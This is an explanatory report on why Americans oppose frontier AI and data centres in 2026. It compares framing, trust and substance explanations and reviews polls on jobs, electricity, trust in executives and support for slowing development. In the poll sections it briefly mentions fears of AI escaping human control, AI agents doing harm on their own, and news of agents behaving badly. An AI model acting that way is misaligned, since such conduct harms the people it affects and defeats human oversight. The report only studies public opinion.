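# Public acceptance of frontier AI: trust, framing and plans for social consequences

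## Three explanations of public opposition to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies and computing sites that produce them. Public acceptance of frontier AI is people's willingness to let its development go ahead. This differs from liking AI, using it or trusting its answers. A person can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a local data centre (a building full of the computers that run such models). In the United States, acceptance had become scarce by the summer of 2026. Candidates of both parties were backing away from data centres that their own leaders had once sought, as Drapeau noted in *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms* (2026). Technology executives mostly concede that the public has turned against them, but they disagree about why, and therefore about what would change people's minds.

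In August 2026 two people in the industry had that argument in public. Gavin Baker, an investor, criticised Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Baker said Amodei had added to the public's dislike of AI, which had increased resistance to data centres. Baker feared that this would make business difficult for AI companies and make the United States lose its lead. He wanted Amodei to present AI in a better light, and repeated the request on X, asking for "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

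Amodei answered on X on 15 August. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he accepted that most people think badly of AI and called that a serious problem, but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He wrote, "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust." He argued that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to exploit them, and that the causes of this distrust go back decades. He thought that a marketing campaign would fail, because most people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a deception, but that "actually curing cancer" would work.

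Baker's complaint and Amodei's reply contain two of the three main explanations of the backlash: the way people describe AI, and distrust of those who make it. Several commentators give the third, that people expect real harms and have heard no convincing plan for dealing with them.

### Framing

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects of it stand out. A speaker can truthfully describe the same AI model by the cures it may find, the jobs it may eliminate or the billionaires it may enrich. According to the framing explanation, Americans oppose AI largely because the people who build it have talked about it as a threat.

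This explanation has some merit. In a 2025 interview recalled in the economist Paul Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. A warning carries more weight coming from someone selling the product. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, dismissed Amodei's talk of an employment crisis as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). An article in Fortune (2026) extended the complaint to Amodei's reassurances, arguing that he implies the rest of the industry is unsafe by tying Anthropic's name so closely to "safety".

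Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published the most developed optimistic alternative, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August, a few days before the exchange. He found it "surprising" that so many AI developers talk of doom, and could not see why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He argued that people feared earlier technologies would leave them behind, but each time more of them ended up prosperous, healthy and free. In his view, whether AI repeats the pattern depends on what people use it for. He expects a hard transition if companies direct it mainly at automating existing work. But if everyone has a personal AI that teaches new skills and helps with invention, he thinks people's abilities may grow as fast as automation does, and jobs may even increase.

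Zuckerberg argues that gloomy talk about AI is mistaken, but he never quite claims that it caused the backlash. When he turns to data centres, he stops relying on optimism and offers local investment, a community fund and free training for skilled trades. He also reports that communities where Meta has invested for a long time support development more than places where speculators have started building. This part of his argument is about the terms offered to communities, though people mostly read the essay as a change of tone.

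The history of AI warnings is a problem for Baker's framing explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job with a warning in May 2023, and the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune (2026) pointed out in a September article on AI warnings that there was no public backlash for either episode to build on, and that data centres were barely a political issue at the time. In September 2026, by contrast, a warning from an Anthropic employee who had been there for four months drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Similar words were received very differently, so something besides the words had changed. A defender of the framing explanation could reply that the warnings about jobs came later than Hinton's, and that repeated warnings have a cumulative effect. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The American people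 really hate data centers* (2026), doubts that chief executives' messages reached many people, since most Americans do not know who Amodei is.

Framing might still matter even if Amodei is not to blame for it. He maintains that he has written about benefits and risks roughly equally and, as Ma reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026), that social media clips feature the gloomiest parts to attract clicks. If so, the public may have got a frightening picture from balanced statements, and more cheerful statements would not necessarily fix it. Ma also noted that Amodei and Altman had softened their predictions about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. If their statements drive public opinion, it should eventually reflect the softer predictions.

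### Trust

Institutional trust is the expectation that a company or government will act competently and in the public's interest when outsiders cannot watch it closely. Amodei attributes public opposition to AI to a lack of this trust. People who already expect technology companies to take advantage of them will apply that expectation to AI, whatever they are told about it.

The timing fits Krugman's explanation better than Baker's. Krugman cites Pew Research Center surveys in which most Americans thought technology companies were good for the country in 2015. That goodwill had disappeared by 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so it was lost before most of the public had any view about AI chatbots. Krugman attributes the loss to the harm done by social media and the declining quality of technology products. He also rejects the idea that people always react this way to new inventions, because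 Americans were very positive about computers and the internet in 1999.

Distrust would also explain why factual reassurance has so little effect. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who wondered after conversations about data-centre deals whether the deals' technical content mattered. Whether the company promised water-saving cooling, millions in taxes or a thousand jobs, people answered, "I don't believe them." Mowshowitz similarly says that people resent the secrecy of the non-disclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign because public trust has already gone.

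Amodei also concluded that candour about risks is at least as good for credibility as silence, because people sense that the risks are real. He offered no evidence for this, and he has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears his own warnings of blame. The others in the exchange weren't disinterested either. Baker speaks as an investor who worries about the industry's business, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with.

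Critics outside the industry suspect that "trust" is one more slogan. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, wrote that executives treat trust as a subjective problem that "a little razzle-dazzle" will overcome, while the harms continue. This is unfair to Amodei, who explicitly rejected a marketing campaign. Still, the word covers both a company's efforts to look trustworthy and arrangements under which it would suffer for breaking a promise.

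### Substance

The substance explanation is that people are reacting to what they expect AI to do to them. In *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (The Atlantic, 2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that disruption has winners and losers, and that many Americans are not convinced they will be among the winners. He says they base this on the last 20 years of technology. Persily therefore treats the fear as a conclusion drawn from experience, which better advertising would not change.

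Casey Newton gave the most detailed version, in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. He lists costs that AI companies impose on other people: higher electricity bills, tax breaks that drain money from public services, emissions, constant low-frequency noise, and a shortage of memory chips that has pushed up the price of laptops and game consoles. On employment he is careful. He sees no AI jobs crisis yet, but cites payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is shrinking by 3.8% a year. He also grants that complaints about data centres' water use have often been overstated, and that companies have begun to pay for power infrastructure and retraining. His objection is to the pace: the costs are growing faster than the industry's plans to address them. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

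Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of *The Verge*, attributes opposition less to future harms than to people's daily experience of AI. In his April 2026 essay *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, he argued that AI "does not have a marketing problem" because people were judging something they already knew. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and nearly everyone had seen AI summaries in search results and AI-generated clutter in their feeds. Patel's deeper complaint is about "software brain", his term for the habit of seeing the world as databases that code can control. AI becomes more useful as people give it access to more of their lives, but most do not want to turn their messages, calendars and habits into data for a technology company. Krugman also attributes opposition to compulsion, since employers require staff to use AI and Google put it into search without an opt-out.

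These writers agree more about why people oppose AI than about how to respond. Newton thinks the industry should pay more of its share, and soon. Patel could not imagine a reward that would justify what AI companies are asking of people. If he is right, people may oppose AI for entirely substantive reasons and still reject anything the companies offer.

Mark Drapeau, a strategist who wants data-centre construction to speed up, is more hopeful. He thinks the problem is the bargain voters are being offered, and that politicians and pollsters who ask how to sell data centres to them have misread it. Voters, he writes, want to know who pays, what remains after construction, and who is accountable if the promises fail. These questions come close to defining a substantive plan, which is a commitment on a social consequence of AI that settles who does what, who pays, when it starts and who can enforce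 it. A company's promise to keep electricity affordable does not yet meet that definition. Drapeau's proposal for electricity mostly would. Each data centre would sign a separate contract with its utility, pay a minimum charge for the capacity it reserves, finance its own substations and grid connections, and owe an exit fee if it withdraws.

### Where the explanations overlap

Amodei attributes public opposition to distrust, but his remedy is to deliver benefits, which fits the substance explanation. He expects a cure for cancer to earn trust that no statement about cancer could. Such a cure would be an enormous benefit, but it is not a substantive plan in the sense above, because nobody has promised it by a date or would owe anything if it failed to arrive. It also would not address the worries of someone who expects to lose a job.

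Plans in turn depend on trust, because people value an offer only as far as they believe someone will keep it. Enforcement can supply part of that confidence. A resident who thinks a developer is lying may still accept a contract with an exit fee if she trusts the utility and the courts to collect it. This helps only where people trust their courts and regulators more than they trust technology companies.

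Zuckerberg's essay shows how hard the three explanations are to separate in practice, because it combines an optimistic description of AI, a set of local commitments and a famous author. Newton wrote in a later Platformer column that the essay's policy proposals fit Meta's commercial interests neatly. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president for civil rights, conceded in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that the essay seems refreshing at first glance beside other executives' pessimism. An unpersuaded reader might dislike the optimism, doubt the commitments or distrust Zuckerberg, and her rejection alone would not show which of these was the reason.

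Krugman thinks several causes of public opposition reinforce one another: the companies' own warnings, being made to use AI, data centres, lost trust and resentment of technology oligarchs. This description is probably right, but it gives little guidance about which cause to change first. Deciding that requires the explanations to make different predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

If framing matters most, changing the wording should change opinion even when the facts, the speaker and the offer stay the same. People should be noticeably more accepting of AI after reading a description that leads with medical research than after reading one that leads with layoffs. Baker's advice would be worth following only if that difference also lasted after people finished reading and after they heard someone argue the opposite.

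If trust matters most, public support for an offer should depend on who makes it. Residents would support a promise to cover their electricity costs if it came from a body they trust, but not if a technology company made the same promise. Better terms from a company they distrust would add little support.

If substance matters most, credible terms should move opinion even when people dislike the messenger, and a commitment backed by money and an enforcer should do better than a vague one. But whether people find terms credible depends partly on trust, so the cleanest test varies the terms and the messenger separately. If a guarantee raises support by the same amount whoever offers it, that would favour substance. If it works only when a trusted body stands behind it, terms and trust are both necessary, and there is little point in arguing over which is the real cause.

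All three could also do badly. Mowshowitz suspects that people's stated objections are often not their real ones, and that answering each would not change much. Some people may simply want AI development to stop. Even if executives' warnings did frighten people in 2025, new wording might not calm them now.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Polls can show that opposition is rising and which reasons people give when asked, but those reasons may not be the causes. In a Gallup breakdown of people's reasons, only 14% of the opposition to data centres came directly from negative views of AI. The writer Zac Hill took this as a sign that the fight is barely about AI. Mowshowitz disagreed, answering that people do not know why they are opposed.

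A correlation shows only that two attitudes go together, for instance that people who distrust AI companies are also less willing to let them build. The distrust may cause the opposition, the opposition may cause the distrust, or something else may cause both. Mowshowitz points out that Americans object to power transmission lines almost as much as to coal plants, so a general dislike of big new construction could account for part of the correlation.

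In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions, so a difference in the groups' average answers that is too large to be luck must come from the text or question. This is the best evidence about cause on a question like this one, but it usually measures what people say a few minutes after reading about an imaginary offer, with nobody arguing against it and nothing at stake.

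A case, such as a town's decision on a data centre, involves a real company, real money and real opponents, but nobody can rerun the decision with one thing changed. For example, Zuckerberg reports that towns with long-standing Meta investment are friendlier to development. The investment may have won them over, or Meta may have picked towns that were already friendly.

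## What opinion polls show people object to

Roughly two in three Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, while 8% thought the pace was too slow and about a quarter thought it was about right. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, even though Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. A YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May found 71%.

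These polls agree closely, but people could give the same answer because they fear job loss, higher electricity bills or human extinction. Pollsters have to ask about each of those fears separately.

### The harms people expect

Job loss ranks at or near the top of people's concerns on almost every measure. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, found that 79% expected fewer jobs over ten years. CBS News (2026) found a lower figure, 65%, among 2,064 adults surveyed on 13–15 May.

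Americans are more hopeful about the economy as a whole than about jobs. The news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of AI sentiment with an online survey of more than 7,300 adults from 1 to 26 October. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an overall score of 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more negative than positive. Faster economic growth was the only one of the six items with more positive than negative answers, by 10 points. On whether AI would create more jobs, negative answers led by 30.4 points. Many people apparently accept the industry's claim that AI will make the country richer but don't expect workers to share in the gains.

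People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the figures were 81% and 26%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which used a broader question, found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut.

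When people rate each concern separately, about as many worry about losing human control of AI as about losing jobs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share said this about protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to minimising environmental harm and growing the economy, but only about half gave it to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

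A second Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Far fewer people expect extinction than worry about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

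*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, has the longest list of possible harms, with results for 13 areas of life. The center asked 1,330 adults about seven of these areas between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 adults about the other six between 16 June and 19 July. In total, 1,241 people took part both times. Small differences in the ranking mean little because the center did not ask about all 13 areas in the same survey.

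| Expected impact of AI over the next 10 years | Positive | Negative | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | Summer |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% | Summer |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% | Summer |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% | Spring |
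| Creative arts | 22% | 43% | Spring |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% | Spring |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | Summer |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | Spring |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | Spring |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | Spring |
| Medical research | 57% | 16% | Spring |

Privacy is the top concern on this list, although it hardly comes up in the public argument between Baker and Amodei. Medical research is the only area where optimists outnumber pessimists, which suggests that most people already believe AI will help to find cures but dislike the other changes they expect from it.

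Electricity ranks low in the table, partly because 26% weren't sure how AI would affect utility bills, but it ranks very high among reasons for opposing a local data centre. Quinnipiac's March respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Among the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise.

Concentrated power is the hardest objection to weigh against the others, because pollsters mostly ask about it indirectly. In March, 5% told Quinnipiac University that the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, while 47% said they do not and 46% did not know enough to say. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers show widespread suspicion of the people in charge, but neither question mentions power, and neither shows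 how much concentrated power matters to people compared with jobs or safety.

### Lists and open questions

When people choose from a list of harms, the list reminds them of some they might not have raised themselves and leaves out whatever the pollster did not think of. The political consultancy Slingshot Strategies avoided both problems in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) by recording 1,087 adults as they answered open questions aloud, between 23 March and 3 April. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Neither electricity nor AI escaping human control was among the most common worries, though a few people remarked that even AI's builders did not seem to feel in control.

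Human control ranks level with jobs when people rate priorities one at a time and can call everything important, but it falls behind when they have to choose. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worries them more. Concern about jobs is the only objection that stays near the top in every question format. People worry more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous AI, and probably more about either than about electricity and the environment, unless they are thinking about a data centre nearby.

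The format also affects which explanation of the backlash a poll appears to support. Quinnipiac's list of reasons for opposing a data centre had three physical or financial reasons (electricity, water and noise) and none about the developer. A resident who thought the company was lying could choose only from those three or choose none. The 72% for electricity is therefore weaker evidence for the substance explanation than it looks. Slingshot's top answer, lack of regulation, fits both the substance and trust explanations, since someone who wants the companies restrained presumably expects them to do harm and doubts they would restrain themselves.

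### How opinion has changed since 2021

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% to 52%, with nearly all of the increase between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
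|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

The timing makes it hard to blame Amodei for the jump in concern. His warning about entry-level jobs came in 2025, two years after the jump, and overall concern has hardly changed since. Hinton's warning of May 2023 came during the jump, which could support the framing explanation, but so did the first mass use of chatbots, and Pew's figures can't separate the two effects.

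Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a similar change among adults under 30, 47% of whom said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024.

Several other measures did get worse in 2026. In Gallup's polling, the overall share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, which returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good fell by only four points, so many of the new pessimists may previously have had no view. Quinnipiac's figure for harm was 53% in late September, after months of news about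 AI agents behaving badly, so this news evidently did not make people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives.

Expectations about jobs worsened in all three surveys that repeated the question. The share of respondents predicting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% over two years in Pew's survey, from 73% to 79% over one year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% over eleven months in Quinnipiac's. Here the timing does fit Baker's account, since some of the increase followed Amodei's interview, but it fits the substance explanation equally well, because young people were also reporting a harder job market.

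The sharpest change was in opposition to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new ones "in your area" rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Mostly the same people answered both times, so a different mix of respondents is unlikely to explain the change. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States barely changed, going from 42% to 39%, a difference well within sampling error.

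### Who objects

Opinion on AI divides less by party than opinion on most political questions, though the gap varies by poll. In late May and early June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September, Labow's figures were 76% and 54%. Different methods may explain the wider gap. Republicans may also have begun to follow President Trump, who by then was publicly resisting a slowdown.

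The partisan gap also depends on the subject of the question. On Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, but the parties were only five points apart on its overall effect on the country. Questions that name Trump divide Americans by party on almost any issue. When Annenberg had earlier asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points.

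The framing explanation doesn't fit this pattern well. If people took their view of AI mainly from leaders they like, Republicans should be content with its pace, but a majority are not. If distrust were behind the opposition, we would expect broad suspicion of this kind, and Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. But we would also expect agreement across parties if AI threatened the jobs of Democrats and Republicans alike. The agreement is therefore evidence against ordinary partisanship, but it doesn't show whether the opposition comes from distrust or from substantive concerns such as jobs.

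Sex and income divide people more than party does on Quinnipiac's question about daily life. In March, 61% of women and 49% of men expected more harm than good, a gap of 12 points, compared with 7 between Democrats and Republicans. The income gap was larger. In households earning under $50,000, 60% expected more harm and 26% more good, while in those earning over $200,000, 41% expected more harm and 52% more good.

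One would expect this gradient if people were judging whether they stood to gain or lose from AI. Trust in AI's leaders does not obviously explain it, since 48% of the richest group thought those leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 45% of the poorest. Well-off Americans seem to expect benefits from AI even though they don't think its leaders represent them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the richest group is small and much more likely to use AI at work.

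The pattern by age is less clear. Fortune reported more concern about AI's pace among people under 30 than among those over 60. YouGov had found the reverse in the spring, with 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older adults calling the pace about right. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also reported that voters over 65 were more worried about speed than those under 30. There is good evidence that concern has risen among young adults, but not that they are now the most hostile group. In Pew's June figures, people over 65 were still the most hostile, at 59%.

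### How a middle option changes the result

Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask whether AI does more harm or more good, but they get very different results. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 39% said more harm, 9% said more good and 52% said equal amounts of each. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which did not offer "equal amounts" as an answer, 53% said more harm, 34% said more good and 13% gave no opinion.

In Gallup's poll, 52% said AI does about equal harm and good, an option Quinnipiac did not offer. If the polls reached identical people and differed only in that option, removing it would have moved 14 points to harm (from 39% to 53%), 25 to good (from 9% to 34%) and 13 to no opinion. On that assumption, the people in the middle lean towards good by nearly two to one. Someone who read only Gallup's 9% would badly underestimate how many Americans see some net benefit in AI, while someone who read only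 Quinnipiac's 53% would miss that many of those people think the harms and benefits are fairly even.

The assumption isn't quite true, because Quinnipiac asked about AI's future effect on people's "day-to-day life", whereas Gallup asked about its present effect on society. Someone may find a chatbot useful and still think deepfakes are ruining politics. The arithmetic therefore makes the middle option's share of the gap look more exact than it is, though the option surely explains a large part of it.

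Pew's question about concern and excitement also has a middle option. The topline from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that Pew alternates the order of "more concerned" and "more excited" but always puts "equally" last, so the order of the first two answers favours neither. The 9% who are "more excited" don't include people who are excited but at least as concerned. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

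Opinion can shift from negative to positive when a poll asks about a narrower use of AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. Slingshot found that people leaned against AI in warfare when asked in general terms, but a plurality supported it when the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran. Other questions are worded in a way that strongly favours one answer. In AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", but few people would probably oppose getting it right.

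The polls are still useful despite these problems. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and said there were too few good tracking studies. A repeated question such as Pew's is valuable because any bias from its wording should be much the same each year, so changes in the results are more trustworthy than the level in any one year.

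### How strongly people hold these views

As of early summer 2026, AI by itself was probably deciding few votes. In Jain's survey, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Expecting extinction made little difference. Of the 27% who thought it likely, roughly 7% (about 2% of all voters surveyed) put AI in their top two.

Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a forecast. A simpler obstacle is that voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to reward. In September, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more.

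Data centres are more likely to move votes. In Annenberg's summer survey, 44% strongly opposed new ones in their area and only 5% strongly supported them, so a local candidate who backs one risks angering many voters to please very few. That could explain why politicians have retreated even though AI ranks so low nationally. But individual views on data centres were not especially fixed. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position.

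### Stated reasons and support for slowing down

People can sincerely give a reason for their view that isn't the real one. As a small example, Slingshot's respondents based their opinions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, less on the product than on how they already felt about Musk. Someone who distrusts a data-centre developer might likewise cite electricity or water use because these sound like better reasons at a public meeting. Polls can't show how often this happens. A developer could learn more by eliminating the problem people cite and seeing whether opposition shrank.

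Dreksler and colleagues also distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do, and note that the vast majority of questions in their database of AI surveys measure beliefs. Acceptance is closer to behaviour, and someone who tells Pew she is more concerned than excited about AI may never attend a zoning hearing.

Support for slowing AI is especially easy to overinterpret. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac gave people four options that month, and 47% chose slowing down. Another 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which is a conditional pause. Together, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or pause, but it would be wrong to count even the 30% as wanting AI development to end.

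Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning a local data centre and different alternatives. The ban had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with required safeguards, more people chose the safeguards than the ban. The group has reasons to like this result, and "safeguards" is an attractive word. Still, some people who would ban a data centre built without AI-specific rules would evidently allow one with safeguards.

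## Trust in companies and governments as a predictor of acceptance

Distrust of the people who make AI is widespread, but Amodei's explanation of the backlash also requires that people who trust the institutions behind AI are more willing to accept it than people who don't, and that their trust is part of the reason. Surveys support the link between trust and acceptance fairly well. It is much harder to show that trust contributes to acceptance, and researchers were already arguing about this in the case of genetically modified food two decades ago.

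### Whom and what people trust

A person who "trusts AI" may trust a chatbot's answers, the company that built it, the executive who runs the company or the government that regulates it. People can trust one of these without trusting the others. For example, someone may rely on ChatGPT for recipes but expect OpenAI to mishandle her data.

Trust in the technology itself is low in the United States and falling. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of Americans did not trust AI at all in May, up nine points since the previous August, while another 27% trusted it only a little. People are more confident that AI works than that it is safe. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, found that 65% of respondents thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were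 safe, secure and ethically sound.

Americans trust businesses with AI no more than they trust the technology itself. Gallup found that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the share fell much more, from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

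People trust some institutions to use AI more than others. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey measured confidence in five kinds of organisation to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, around 80% of people had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare institutions, compared with 64% for big technology companies, 60% for other commercial organisations such as banks and retailers, and 58% for their national government. Confidence in big technology companies was lower in the United States, at 60% or less.

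Trust in individual executives is low too. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%. He was followed by Altman (31%), Elon Musk (30%), Zuckerberg (29%), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google (26%) and Amodei (24%). The least trusted were Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%), the chairman and chief executive of Palantir, a data company that works for the Pentagon and the immigration authorities.

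The order of the CEOs means little, because the poll had just over 1,000 respondents and gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. In *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026), each CEO's "trust" and "don't trust" figures also add up to exactly 100%, with "don't trust" at 81% for Karp and 69% for Altman. The published results therefore have no separate category for people who have never heard of Karp or Amodei, and many of those people were probably counted under "don't trust". Amodei's seventh place is weak evidence that his warnings reduced trust in him.

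Zuckerberg is well known, so his low score probably has more to do with his record than with unfamiliarity. Russell Brandom, AI editor of the news site TechCrunch, argued that people judge Zuckerberg's promises about AI by their experience of social media. Common Dreams (2026) quoted Brandom's conclusion that Zuckerberg's August essay showed "how the trust was lost in the first place."

Americans are also less likely than people in any other country surveyed to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on AI, reports that 31% do, compared with a global average of 54%.

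Americans lean towards more regulation of AI, although distrust of the regulator might be expected to reduce support for it. According to Stanford HAI, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. Among the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body and only 8% wanted no regulation. In a seven-country experiment, trust in technology firms did not predict support for regulation. So even if trust predicts whether people accept AI, it may be a poor predictor of which policies they favour.

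### A model of trust and acceptance

The largest study of how trust and acceptance are related is the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey. More than 48,000 people answered it between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. They asked how willing people were to rely on such a system and share information with it, and how far they accepted and approved of its use.

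Trust and acceptance had a correlation of 0.70, which is very high for survey attitudes. But people who trust AI also tend to expect more benefits from it, know more about it and think better of the institutions in charge. To separate these influences, the researchers used a path model, a statistical model that splits the link between two attitudes into a direct part and parts that run through other attitudes. It used answers from 46,524 people and had four groups of attitudes as its starting points:

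- **Institutional:** the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate, together with confidence in companies, governments, universities and health organisations to use AI in the public interest.
- **Benefits:** how far people expect good results from AI.
- **Knowledge:** how well people think they understand and can use AI, and whether they have had any training.
- **Risks:** how concerned people are about harms such as job loss, misinformation and cyberattacks.

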